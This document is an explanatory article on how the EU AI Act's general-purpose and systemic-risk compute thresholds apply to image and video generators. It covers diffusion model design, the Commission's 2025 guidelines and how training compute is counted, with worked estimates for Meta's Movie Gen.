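# Image and video generators under training-compute thresholds for systemic risk

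## Image and video generators and the two EU compute thresholds

Image and video generators are AI models that turn a written prompt, and sometimes a picture, into new images or video clips. Stable Diffusion generates still images, while OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo generate video. The European Union regulates them under the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. The Act's heaviest duties for model developers depend largely on how much computation went into training. Lawmakers wrote that part of the Act mainly with language models in mind, such as those behind ChatGPT.

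The largest video generators seem to meet the same numerical test. The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above that level. Its list includes GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP; Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at 3.8 × 10^25; and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, but no image generators. Epoch gives no figure for the three video models and labels their inclusion speculative, because their developers disclosed too little for a calculation. It inferred their scale because their clips looked better than those of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly under 10^25 FLOP, and because OpenAI and Google have more computing hardware than Meta needed for that model.

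If Epoch is right, a model that only makes video clips took about as much computation to train as GPT-4, which can write software and pass professional exams. EU law then applies the same presumption to both. Whether that is sensible depends on what capabilities the computation produces in each model.

### How a generator works

Almost all modern text-to-video generators are latent diffusion transformers, according to *SQuad* (2026), a paper on making them run more efficiently. Many image generators share this design, which combines a network that compresses pictures, a text encoder that processes the prompt, and a transformer that does the generating.

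Raw video is large, so a network called a variational autoencoder compresses it first. The network learns to shrink a clip and then rebuild it with as little loss as possible. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026), a study of video models for road footage, uses clips of 25 frames, each 320 by 416 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or about 10 million numbers per clip. The encoder reduces each clip to 7 compressed ("latent") frames of 40 by 52 positions with 16 values each, or about 233,000 numbers. In the recipe that *Moving Alphabet* (2026) treats as standard, the transformer then groups neighbouring positions into two-by-two patches. Each patch is one latent token, comparable to a word piece in a language model. With that recipe, a driving clip would become 3,640 tokens.

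Longer clips need many more tokens. *ViDecide* (2026) trains a video model to solve puzzles, using 144 tokens per latent frame and up to 80 latent frames per clip. At that maximum, 20 seconds of low-resolution video takes 11,520 tokens. The transformer usually compares every token with every other, so compute grows faster than clip length. This is a large part of why video needs so much more compute than still images.

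The text encoder turns the prompt into numbers that steer the transformer. Developers commonly use one that is already trained. The *Moving Alphabet* model uses two encoders that other groups had trained, and its developers left both unchanged.

The transformer learns by removing noise. In each training step the software takes a compressed clip z₀ and some random noise ε, picks a noise level σ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

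z_σ = (1 − σ) z₀ + σ ε

At σ = 0 the clip is intact, and at σ = 1 only noise remains. The transformer receives the blend, the noise level and the encoded caption, and predicts the difference ε − z₀, the direction from the clean clip to the noise. The training software measures the error, adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a very large number of clips. Developers sometimes omit the caption (one time in ten for *Moving Alphabet*) so that the model also learns to predict without a prompt. During generation, the software can then compare the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and push the result further toward the prompt.

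Generation reverses this process. *On the Resilience of Text-to-Video Diffusion Models to Hardware Faults* (2026) describes how the software starts from pure noise and the transformer removes a little of it at each of several steps, using the same parameters every time. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the denoised latents into frames.

An older rival design works more like a language model. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, explains it through VideoGPT. In VideoGPT, the compressor replaces each small region of the video with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook of, for example, 1,024 patterns. The clip becomes a string of code numbers, and a transformer learns to predict each number from those before it. This approach, which developers call autoregressive, also makes it easier to build one model that produces both text and pictures, since both are sequences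 of discrete symbols.

The noise-removal objective rewards predicting what footage looks like and does not directly reward answering questions, writing code or knowing chemistry. A model that predicts footage very well may have to learn a good deal about how objects move and persist, but how much it learns is disputed.

### Training compute, and why regulators count it

One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of such steps used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is the number of steps it performs per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, 10^23 FLOP would take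 about 530 chips running for a week, and 10^25 FLOP about a thousand chips running for a year. Real training runs take longer because chips do not reach their top speed. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million, counting only chip rental for the final training run and assuming a rental price they describe as rather optimistic.

Compute thresholds appeal to regulators largely for practical reasons. A developer can work out training compute before training starts, since a large run requires booking thousands of chips in advance. Capabilities show up only in tests of the finished model, and nobody knows the number of users until after release. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data. Training cost also rises with compute, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. According to *Defending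 Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), laws use compute mainly because it makes potentially dangerous systems easy to identify early, "albeit imperfectly".

For language models, there is decent evidence that training compute is connected with risk. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls fairly predictably as training compute grows, a pattern described by scaling laws, and that lower error tends to bring better performance on useful tasks. Epoch AI treats training compute as a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with scores on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. But the argument from compute to risk has three steps (compute to error, error to capability, capability to risk), and Heim and Koessler stress that all three are loose. They call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and want regulators to use it only as an initial filter, followed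 by closer tests.

The evidence is thinner for images and video. When Epoch AI compiled its list, it could not estimate the compute of video generators from benchmark scores because there were no standard benchmarks for leading image and video models, so it used viewers' preferences between clips instead. Viewer preference is a reasonable measure of picture quality, but a model that makes better-looking clips is not obviously more dangerous. Heim and Koessler raise a similar worry about specialised biology models, saying that a compute threshold for a particular field makes sense only if more compute is strongly correlated with more risk in that field.

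### The two thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. Above this threshold, the Commission will normally treat a text-to-image or text-to-video generator as a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The threshold is roughly the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. According to the Commission's summary, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU also needs a representative inside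 it. Providers of free and open-source models can be exempt from some of these duties, but not from the copyright policy or the public summary.

The upper threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is a hundred times higher and is set in the Act itself. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". It is then classed as a model with systemic risk unless the provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce EU-wide risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack. The open-source exemptions no longer apply.

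These duties took effect in stages:

| Date | What changed or will change |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for providers placing new general-purpose models on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce them, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

A video generator that reached the EU market in June 2025 therefore has two years longer to comply than one that arrived that September. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. The EU has since postponed other parts of the Act, notably the rules for high-risk AI systems, through amendments known as the AI Omnibus. But enforcement against model providers began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission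 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Two positions on media generators

One view is that the 10^25 presumption is too broad when it covers video generators, because their harms, such as sexual images of real people, fraud using someone else's face, and copyright infringement, are serious but not catastrophic. On this view, they are not comparable to the harms from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, since they describe image and video models as typically narrower than language models, which can store knowledge and reason. Heim and Koessler also accept that some high-compute models may pose minimal concerns, although they do not name video generators among them.

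Supporters of this position can also point out that the EU already addresses many of these harms through rules that don't depend on compute. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this ban alongside the one on social scoring. Deepfakes have needed a label since August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that when manipulated sexual images from the Grok tool spread on X in January 2026, the Commission opened its investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Copyright duties apply from the lower compute threshold, which Heim and Koessler think is the right place for them because copyright risks arise whatever the amount of compute.

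The opposing position is that large media generators belong above the systemic-risk threshold, for two reasons. The first is mass deception. The European Commission counts harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the large-scale harms that the systemic-risk duties address, and convincing video of events that never happened is an obvious possible means of manipulation.

The other reason is that developers increasingly build these models as simulators of the physical world. OpenAI wrote in *Sora 2 is here* (2025) that simple behaviours such as object permanence (things continue to exist when out of view) had emerged in the first Sora from scaling up training compute, and that world simulation is critical for training AI that understands physical reality. OpenAI has since withdrawn the Sora product, but this line of research continues elsewhere. In *Genie 3*, a talk on an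 interactive video model from Google DeepMind, Ball and Spencer presented such models as a way to train AI agents in an unlimited supply of simulated environments, and as a step towards artificial general intelligence. Genie 3's successor, announced in October 2026, does more than make clips, since it draws on the company's Gemini models for the reasoning that keeps a simulated world coherent, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page.

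These claims call for some caution because they come from developers describing their own products, and object permanence is far from a dangerous capability. Such abilities also may not require enormous training runs. *ViDecide* trained an existing video model with only 5 billion parameters to solve planning puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. If further training can get a model that small to plan, the simulator argument may be a reason to watch video models closely, but not much of a reason to set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

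## How the Commission decides whether a generator is a general-purpose model

The 10^25 presumption applies only to general-purpose AI models. If a video generator is not one, its provider has neither the basic duties nor the systemic-risk duties, however much compute the training took. Rules on AI systems, such as the deepfake label, still apply. A provider could therefore first argue that its model is not general-purpose. Whether it is depends on a definition in the Act, two recitals that guide its interpretation, and the numerical test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines.

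### The definition and its two recitals

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Other developers must also be able to build it into a variety of products. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, whether customers can download it or reach it only through a website. It excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release.

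The article also mentions training on large amounts of data "using self-supervision at scale", which means that the training signal comes from the data rather than from human labels. Generators fit this description fairly well because they learn to remove noise that software has added, although they usually train on captions too. A model trained without self-supervision could still qualify, because the article's phrase "including where" makes this kind of training an example rather than a condition.

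The article does not specify how many tasks make a wide range. The recitals, which are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, give a little more guidance. Under recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they allow "flexible generation of content", including text, audio, images and video.

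Recital 99 is probably the best legal argument for covering generators. Lawmakers mentioned images and video by name, though they may have been thinking mainly of chatbots. The Commission took the same view before it wrote the guidelines. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers that was online by March 2025, states that a model working only in images or video can be general "if the modality is flexible enough".

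### The indicative criterion

Paragraph 17 of the European Commission's guidelines gives an indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. The model's training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and it must be able to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission chose this criterion because it decided that listing the tasks a general-purpose model must perform was not feasible, and because it wanted a test that small firms could apply without much effort.

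Compute appealed to the Commission because it combines the two quantities in recital 98, the number of parameters and the amount of training data, in a single number. Training a language model takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model with one billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, which puts a figure on "a large amount of data".

The Commission's FAQ on the guidelines describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". Under paragraph 20, models that meet the criterion but lack generality do not count as general-purpose, and models that have generality count even if they do not meet the criterion. The Commission expects both exceptions to be rare. It may later add benchmark scores to the test.

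A model that produces both text and images, such as a chatbot with native image generation, can meet the second condition through its text output alone. The visual part of the criterion matters for generators that produce only images or video.

### How the threshold moved from 10^22 to 10^23

Three months earlier, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, had proposed a stricter test. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, which opened in April 2025, proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, above which the AI Office would presume that any model able to generate "text and/or images" was general-purpose unless there was evidence to the contrary.

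The AI Office based that figure on four models with between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. The European Commission explains the change in a footnote to the final text. Several of the original examples fell below 10^23 FLOP, but academic groups or research non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission considered them unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The final annex has eight examples, ranging from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

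This is a reasonable basis for a threshold for language models, but a weak one for image and video generators. Only one of the eight examples makes images, and none makes video. The AI Office's draft estimate already put the image model above 10^23 FLOP. A video generator probably passes 10^23 FLOP at a smaller size than an image generator, because a clip contains many more tokens than a still image. The Commission gives no sign of having considered whether the same threshold suits both.

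The final text also no longer mentions presumptions, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. In practice this may not help providers much, since a company whose model meets the criterion still has to explain why it should not count as general-purpose. The presumption at 10^25 FLOP is in the Act itself, so the Commission could not remove it in the same way.

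The more important change for media generators is in what a model must be able to produce to qualify. The draft test covered any model that generated images, with or without a text prompt, and did not mention video. The final criterion adds speech and video, but covers image and video models only if they generate from text prompts.

### Whether many kinds of picture are many kinds of task

In paragraph 19, the European Commission explains why it chose these kinds of output. It ranks language first because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and "no other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." It also includes image and video models, though they are narrower, because they can produce many kinds of visual output and so serve many distinct tasks.

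The last step closely follows the wording of recital 99, and the Commission offers no further argument for it. Whether it holds depends on how one counts tasks. If a designer uses an image generator to draw a product mock-up and a teacher uses it to draw a diagram of the heart, these are two tasks when counted by what the users get done, but one when counted by what the model does, which is to turn a description into a picture. A language model qualifies either way, because translating a contract and debugging a program require different skills and serve different purposes.

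The Commission cannot count tasks by the user's purpose alone, because some of the models it exempts would then qualify as general-purpose. A speech synthesiser can read audiobooks, give directions to drivers and answer phones, yet the Commission treats it as narrow. The exception for music generators is even harder to explain, because they turn open-ended prompts into a very wide range of outputs, as image generators do. It is hard to see from paragraph 19 why generating music is one narrow activity when generating pictures is not.

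One possible defence is that pictures carry practical information in a way that music mostly does not. A picture can be a floor plan, a map or a design for a web page. Generators may also be able to solve problems. In the *ViDecide* experiments, a small video model learned to solve planning puzzles, which suggests that such a network can work through a problem by drawing the solution, at least after further training. If large generators can do many things of this kind, the case for calling them general is much stronger, because it rests on distinct skills and not just on varied subject matter. The Commission did not make this argument in 2025. Its conclusion about generators looks safer than its reasoning, mainly because recital 99 directly supports the conclusion.

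### Large models that the Commission leaves out

The guidelines contain several hypothetical models trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, that the European Commission would still leave out. Five of them produce pictures or sound:

| Model trained specifically for | Output that meets the criterion, according to the Commission | What the user supplies | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
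| Increasing image resolution (upscaling) | Images | A complete picture | Finer detail |
| Filling gaps in images (inpainting) | Images | A picture with a part missing | The missing part |
| Generating speech from text | Speech | The words | A voice |
| Generating music | Sung lyrics | A prompt that includes the lyrics | Music and a sung performance |
| Generating sound effects | Speech of low quality | Not specified | The sounds |

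The Commission also excludes models that only transcribe speech, models that play chess or video games, and models of weather or physical systems. All but the transcription models fail the criterion itself, because they don't generate language, or images or video from text.

Each exclusion applies only if the model can competently perform just a narrow set of tasks. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, another law firm's reading, treats such models as outside the category with less qualification. The exclusion would no longer fit if a company built a model purely for upscaling and later discovered that it could also draw pictures from scratch, because the provider's intention does not settle whether a model is general-purpose.

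The model must also do a task competently for the task to count. The sound-effects model can produce speech but cannot keep it consistent over a brief conversation, so the Commission disregards this ability. By the same standard, a video generator whose characters talk would not qualify as a general-purpose model through its speech unless the dialogue stayed consistent.

The Commission does not state what the excluded models have in common, but the best inference from its examples is that each performs one fixed operation, usually on content that the user has already supplied. A narrow range of subjects cannot be the common feature, since an upscaler works on photographs of anything and a speech synthesiser reads any text. An ordinary text-to-image model is different because a ten-word prompt leaves most of the picture's content for the model to fill in.

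Music fits the rule least well because the model composes much of the result itself. But the Commission specifies that the prompts include lyrics, and Bird & Bird read the exception as covering a model whose user must still provide them. The exception might therefore not cover a model that writes both lyrics and music.

The upscaling and inpainting examples also appear to contain a mistake. The Commission writes that these models meet the criterion because they can generate images, but the criterion requires text-to-image generation, and a pure upscaler needs no text. The upscaling example appeared in the April draft, when any image output was enough, and the Commission seems to have kept the old reasoning after changing the test. The result for an upscaler is the same either way, but the mismatch leaves some doubt about whether the criterion applies to a generator that takes no text prompt.

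### Three kinds of generator that the guidelines do not settle

A model that animates a still photograph and accepts no written prompt does not meet the criterion under the wording of paragraph 17, whatever its compute, but it might under the reasoning in the upscaling example. Its status therefore depends on the definition, which does not clearly settle the case. The model only continues the picture it receives, but it invents nearly all of the later frames, whereas an upscaler mostly preserves what is already there. If the model has no other use, exclusion seems more likely than not.

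A provider could not achieve this by removing the text box from its app. The European Commission explained in its earlier questions and answers that the duties for general-purpose models apply to the model regardless of its eventual use. If the network can follow text prompts, it remains a text-to-video model even when a product hides that ability.

Many image editors take a picture and a written instruction, such as "remove the car" or "turn this sketch into a photograph". The Commission does not specify whether editing counts as text-to-image generation, but these editors let the user choose the operation, which the excluded models do not. An open-ended editor is therefore, if anything, more general than a model that only generates images from descriptions. An editor that can only remove backgrounds belongs with the excluded inpainting model.

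Many editing models will be adaptations of someone else's generator. The company that adapts the model usually does not take on a provider's duties. According to the European Commission, it does so only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

Interactive world simulators, such as Google DeepMind's Genie 3, are the hardest of the three to classify. They produce video continuously as a user or software agent moves through a scene. If a written prompt creates the scene, the output is text-to-video in the ordinary sense, even though actions steer it afterwards. If the model works only from a starting picture and a stream of actions, it falls outside the wording of the criterion, as the photo animator does.

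The Commission's exceptions for models that play video games or model physical systems do not closely fit an action-only simulator, though its provider might also cite them. A simulator generates the game rather than playing it, and a weather model covers one kind of system, while a general simulator is supposed to produce almost any environment. Google DeepMind also promotes Genie 3 as a training ground for AI agents, which would conflict with a claim that the model is narrow.

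It would be much easier to argue that a simulator trained only on road footage is not a general-purpose model. It might still count as one, because the European Commission has written that a model can remain general-purpose even if developers tune it to be particularly good at tasks in one domain. The answer would probably depend on whether the simulator could do anything else competently.

### Whether the test has changed, and who has signed the Code

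The Commission does not appear to have revised the guidelines. In May 2026, the European Commission's publication page for *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still offered only the July 2025 version. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown dated 30 July 2026, still gives the threshold as 10^23 FLOP after the AI Omnibus amendments. The AI Office has also published answers to common questions about how it interprets the definition, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines when technology or experience requires it, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

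Providers now have to take a position on whether their models are general-purpose. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests show the AI Office expects companies to have already checked their models against the general-purpose criteria.

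Some makers of image and video models have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the duties for general-purpose models. In September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) included Black Forest Labs and Bria AI, which specialise in image generation, as well as Google and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, had signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Runway, Stability AI, Midjourney, Adobe and Meta were not on the list.

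The two signatures from specialists in image generation are some evidence that parts of the industry accept the Commission's reading, since a specialist would have little reason to sign if it were confident that the rules did not cover it. A signature does not prove that a company's models are general-purpose, however. Absence from the list is weaker evidence that a company rejects the Commission's reading. Meta and Black Forest Labs, for instance, have signed a different EU code, on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission.

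The duties still apply to providers that have not signed the Code of Practice. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, these providers should send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply. Orrick notes that they may also receive more requests for information.

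## How the training compute of a generator is counted

Providers have to estimate the training compute that both thresholds depend on. The European Commission accepts any method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%, and an annex to the guidelines describes two. One calculates compute from the chips used and how long they ran, and the other counts the arithmetic operations the model performs. For many language models the second method comes down to a single multiplication, but the same calculation can miss about half of the compute for a large video generator.

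### Counting from the hardware

The hardware formula is

C = N · L · H · U

Here N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

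The European Commission applies the formula to an unnamed image diffusion model with one billion parameters, whose developer reported 200,000 hours of training on A100 chips. That makes 7.2 × 10^8 chip-seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 50%:

7.2 × 10^8 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23, which puts the annex's only image model at the lower threshold. The estimate assumes 50% utilisation. At 40%, it would be 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below the threshold. A provider can take the actual utilisation from its own records, but an outsider usually has to guess it.

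The hardware method suits image and video generators well because it works for any design. However, it can overcount, because training software often saves memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The Commission lets providers exclude this repeated work. If the software recalculates all the intermediate results, the chips do about a third more arithmetic than the provider has to count.

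Chips work faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. H must therefore be the chip's peak speed at the precision the provider used. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic shortens the training run without lowering the count.

### Counting from the architecture

The other method multiplies the number of full passes made during training by the number of operations in each. A full pass consists of a forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, and a backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust each parameter. For "some dense large language models", the European Commission offers a shortcut:

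C ≈ 6 · P · D

Training a dense model, in which every parameter is used for every token, takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four.

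D includes repeats. One language model in the annex went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, and the Commission enters about 10 trillion.

For a generator, D is the number of latent tokens. In *Movie Gen* (2024), Meta's paper on its video generator, the longest training clips have 256 frames of 768 by 768 pixels. Compressing such a clip eightfold in height, width and time, then dividing it into the usual two-by-two patches, leaves 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens.

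However, a latent token has no standard size. If Meta's compressor had reduced the time dimension fourfold instead of eightfold, the same clip would have produced twice as many tokens. Two developers could therefore train on identical footage and have very different values of D.

The number of denoising steps does not affect D, because training on a clip takes one full pass at a single noise level. *Movie Gen* needs 50 steps to produce a finished clip, but those steps happen when the model is used. They enter the training count only if the provider generates clips as training material. If training repeats a clip at a different noise level, its tokens count again, as they do for repeated text.

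### The cost of comparing tokens

The shortcut leaves out most of the arithmetic in attention, the part of a transformer that compares tokens with one another. The comparisons have no parameters of their own, so P does not reflect them. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that they add 2 · layers · sequence length · width operations per token to a forward pass, where width is how many numbers the model uses to represent one token internally.

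Training triples this cost, because of the backward pass. A video generator such as Movie Gen roughly doubles it again. In a language model each token attends only to the tokens before it, while in Movie Gen every token attends to every other. The operations per training token are then approximately

6P + 12 · layers · sequence length · width

Kaplan and colleagues could ignore the second term because most of their models handled only 1,024 tokens at a time. For long video it can be the larger of the two. According to *Movie Gen*, the transformer has 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and a width of 6,144. The first term is 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP per token. For a full-length clip at high resolution, the second is

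12 × 48 × 73,728 × 6,144 ≈ 2.6 × 10^11

Meta trained the model on small images first, then on low-resolution video, and finally on high-resolution video. Multiplying the published number of examples by the tokens in each gives these totals:

| Training stage | Examples processed | Tokens per example | 6PD (10^24 FLOP) | With attention (10^24 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 256 pixels | 1.94 billion | 256 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
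| Video, 256 pixels | 394.8 million | 8,192 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Video, 768 pixels | 73.8 million | 73,728 | 0.98 | 2.40 |
| Total | | | 1.65 | 3.16 |

6PD leaves out 48% of the compute. Almost all of the shortfall comes from the last stage, which has by far the fewest examples but the longest sequences. For the images, attention adds only about half a percent.

The total assumes that every clip had the maximum number of tokens, although shorter clips had as few as half. This probably makes it slightly too high, since more than half of the training clips lasted 15 to 16 seconds. The 6P term is also slightly too large because some of the parameters process the caption and not the video. The published dimensions suggest that these are about an eighth of all parameters, and leaving them out lowers the total to roughly 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The calculation also omits fine-tuning, which used far fewer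 chips. None of this explains why Epoch AI's estimate is about three times higher, at just under 10^25 FLOP.

The term missing from 6PD could determine whether a generator near the upper threshold is counted as crossing it. If a larger generator had the same proportions as Movie Gen, 6PD would give only 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP when the real total was already 10^25, an error far outside the 30% margin.

The correction for attention depends on the generator's design. A generator that compares each token with only some of the others performs fewer operations, and its provider should count only those. Including attention also makes the choice of compressor matter even more. If the compressor produced twice as many tokens per clip, the attention compute would quadruple, and training on a full-length Movie Gen clip would take about 3.2 times as much compute.

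### The footnote on when the shortcut works

In a footnote, the European Commission restricts the shortcut to "large" models, for which it says attention uses negligible compute. It defines a model as large if its number of parameters is significantly greater than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in its context.

Movie Gen meets the condition that a model's parameter count exceed one-twelfth of its token count. It has 30 billion parameters, almost five million times the 6,144 required for its 73,728 tokens. Yet attention accounts for more than half of its compute in the main training stage.

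The footnote seems to contain a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, compare one-twelfth of the context length with the model's width, not its number of parameters. They write that attention is a relatively small part of the total compute when the width is greater than one-twelfth of the context length. Movie Gen's width is 6,144, exactly one-twelfth of its context length, so it does not meet this condition.

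The difference is very large. Under the Commission's version, a model with one billion parameters would qualify until its context approached 12 billion tokens. Even the original condition needs some care with video. When a typical language model's width is one-twelfth of its context, attention already takes as much compute as all the operations involving parameters. In a generator that compares tokens in both directions, this happens when the width is one-sixth of the context.

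The mistake should not help a provider that reads the rest of the annex, because the Commission offers the familiar 6PD shortcut only for some language models, and its general formula covers every operation in a pass, including attention. But a company could easily apply 6PD to a video model, check the footnote and conclude in good faith that its estimate was sound.

Calculating the compute again from the hardware would probably expose the problem. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss verifying what providers declare by checking whether different measurement methods agree. They also identify complex architectures as a difficulty and see a need for standardised methods.

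Meta used up to 6,144 H100 chips for its media models. The annex assumes that an H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 50% utilisation. At that rate, 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP would take all the chips about 12 days, and the 6PD figure would take six. An official with access to the training records should be able to tell which estimate is closer.

### Two definitions of training compute

The European Commission uses the term "training compute" in two senses. For the 10^23 test, a provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters, which means the training passes. For the 10^25 test, it counts cumulative compute, which also includes other work that improves the model's capabilities. Recital 111 of the Act lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what cumulative compute covers. As a general rule, the Commission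 says providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

The Commission requires a provider to use the cumulative measure when assessing whether its model has systemic risk. The narrower definition is for models without systemic risk, so the provider would otherwise need to know whether its model has systemic risk before choosing how to count.

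A generator can therefore have two correct training-compute figures, one for each threshold. If its training passes took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and generating private training data took another 2 × 10^24, the provider uses 9 × 10^24 for the lower threshold and the total, 1.1 × 10^25, for the upper one.

Training compute accumulates across versions of a model. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run, whether before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. Meta, for example, trained *Movie Gen* further so that it could insert a particular person's face into a video and edit existing footage. The compute for such additions seems to count toward the same total, so a generator that its provider keeps improving for years could cross 10^25 FLOP long after its first release.

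### What the cumulative count includes

The Commission wrote its detailed rules with no particular kind of model in mind. Applied to image and video generators, they give these results:

| Compute spent on | Does it count towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Writing captions with another AI model | Yes, unless the captions are public |
| Generating training clips, including rejected ones | Yes, unless the clips are public |
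| Training several versions and averaging their parameters | Yes, for every version in the average |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training a reward model that scores clips | No |
| Generating clips only to test the model | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

Few videos come with a good description, so developers routinely have another model write captions. *Movie Gen* used an 8-billion-parameter version of a Llama 3 video model to caption 70% of its clips and a 70-billion-parameter version for the rest. The European Commission counts the forward passes that produce synthetic data such as these captions toward the generator's training compute, but does not ask the provider to add the compute used to train the captioning model.

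Counting the compute used to caption the training clips would add little to Movie Gen's total. A forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, or about 5.3 × 10^10 FLOP per token across the two caption models. Even if these models processed 10,000 tokens for each of 100 million clips, they would use 5.3 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 2% of the compute for training the generator.

Generating video takes far more compute, because the denoising steps count in generation. One forward pass over a full-length Movie Gen clip takes about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP. With 50 steps and two predictions per step (one with the prompt and one without), a finished clip takes 100 forward passes, or 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP. Training on that clip once takes only as much compute as three forward passes.

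Suppose a provider generated 10 million such clips and trained on the best million. The Commission counts rejected samples too, because the provider could not have selected the best without generating the others. Generating the clips would take about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to cross the upper threshold by itself, while training once on the selected clips would take only about 3 × 10^22 FLOP. A generator of moderate size could therefore come under the presumption mainly because of how its provider made the training data.

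The rule on rejected samples may be hard to follow. A company may generate many datasets and use only fragments of them, so it would have to trace which computation led to which training example. The Commission excludes data generation experiments that fail completely and whose results the company discards, but it is not obvious how to distinguish a failed experiment from a batch with very few good clips.

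The Commission does not count the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because providers may be unable to distinguish it from other public material. This makes sense for AI-generated pictures that a developer collects from the web without knowing their origin. But read literally, the exception also covers clips that a provider generates and publishes itself, even though the provider knows exactly how much compute they took.

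#### Distillation and reused parameters

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it to make generators that need fewer denoising steps. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total, even when the student gains abilities from the teacher's very large training run. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* lists knowledge distillation among the loopholes in compute thresholds for this reason.

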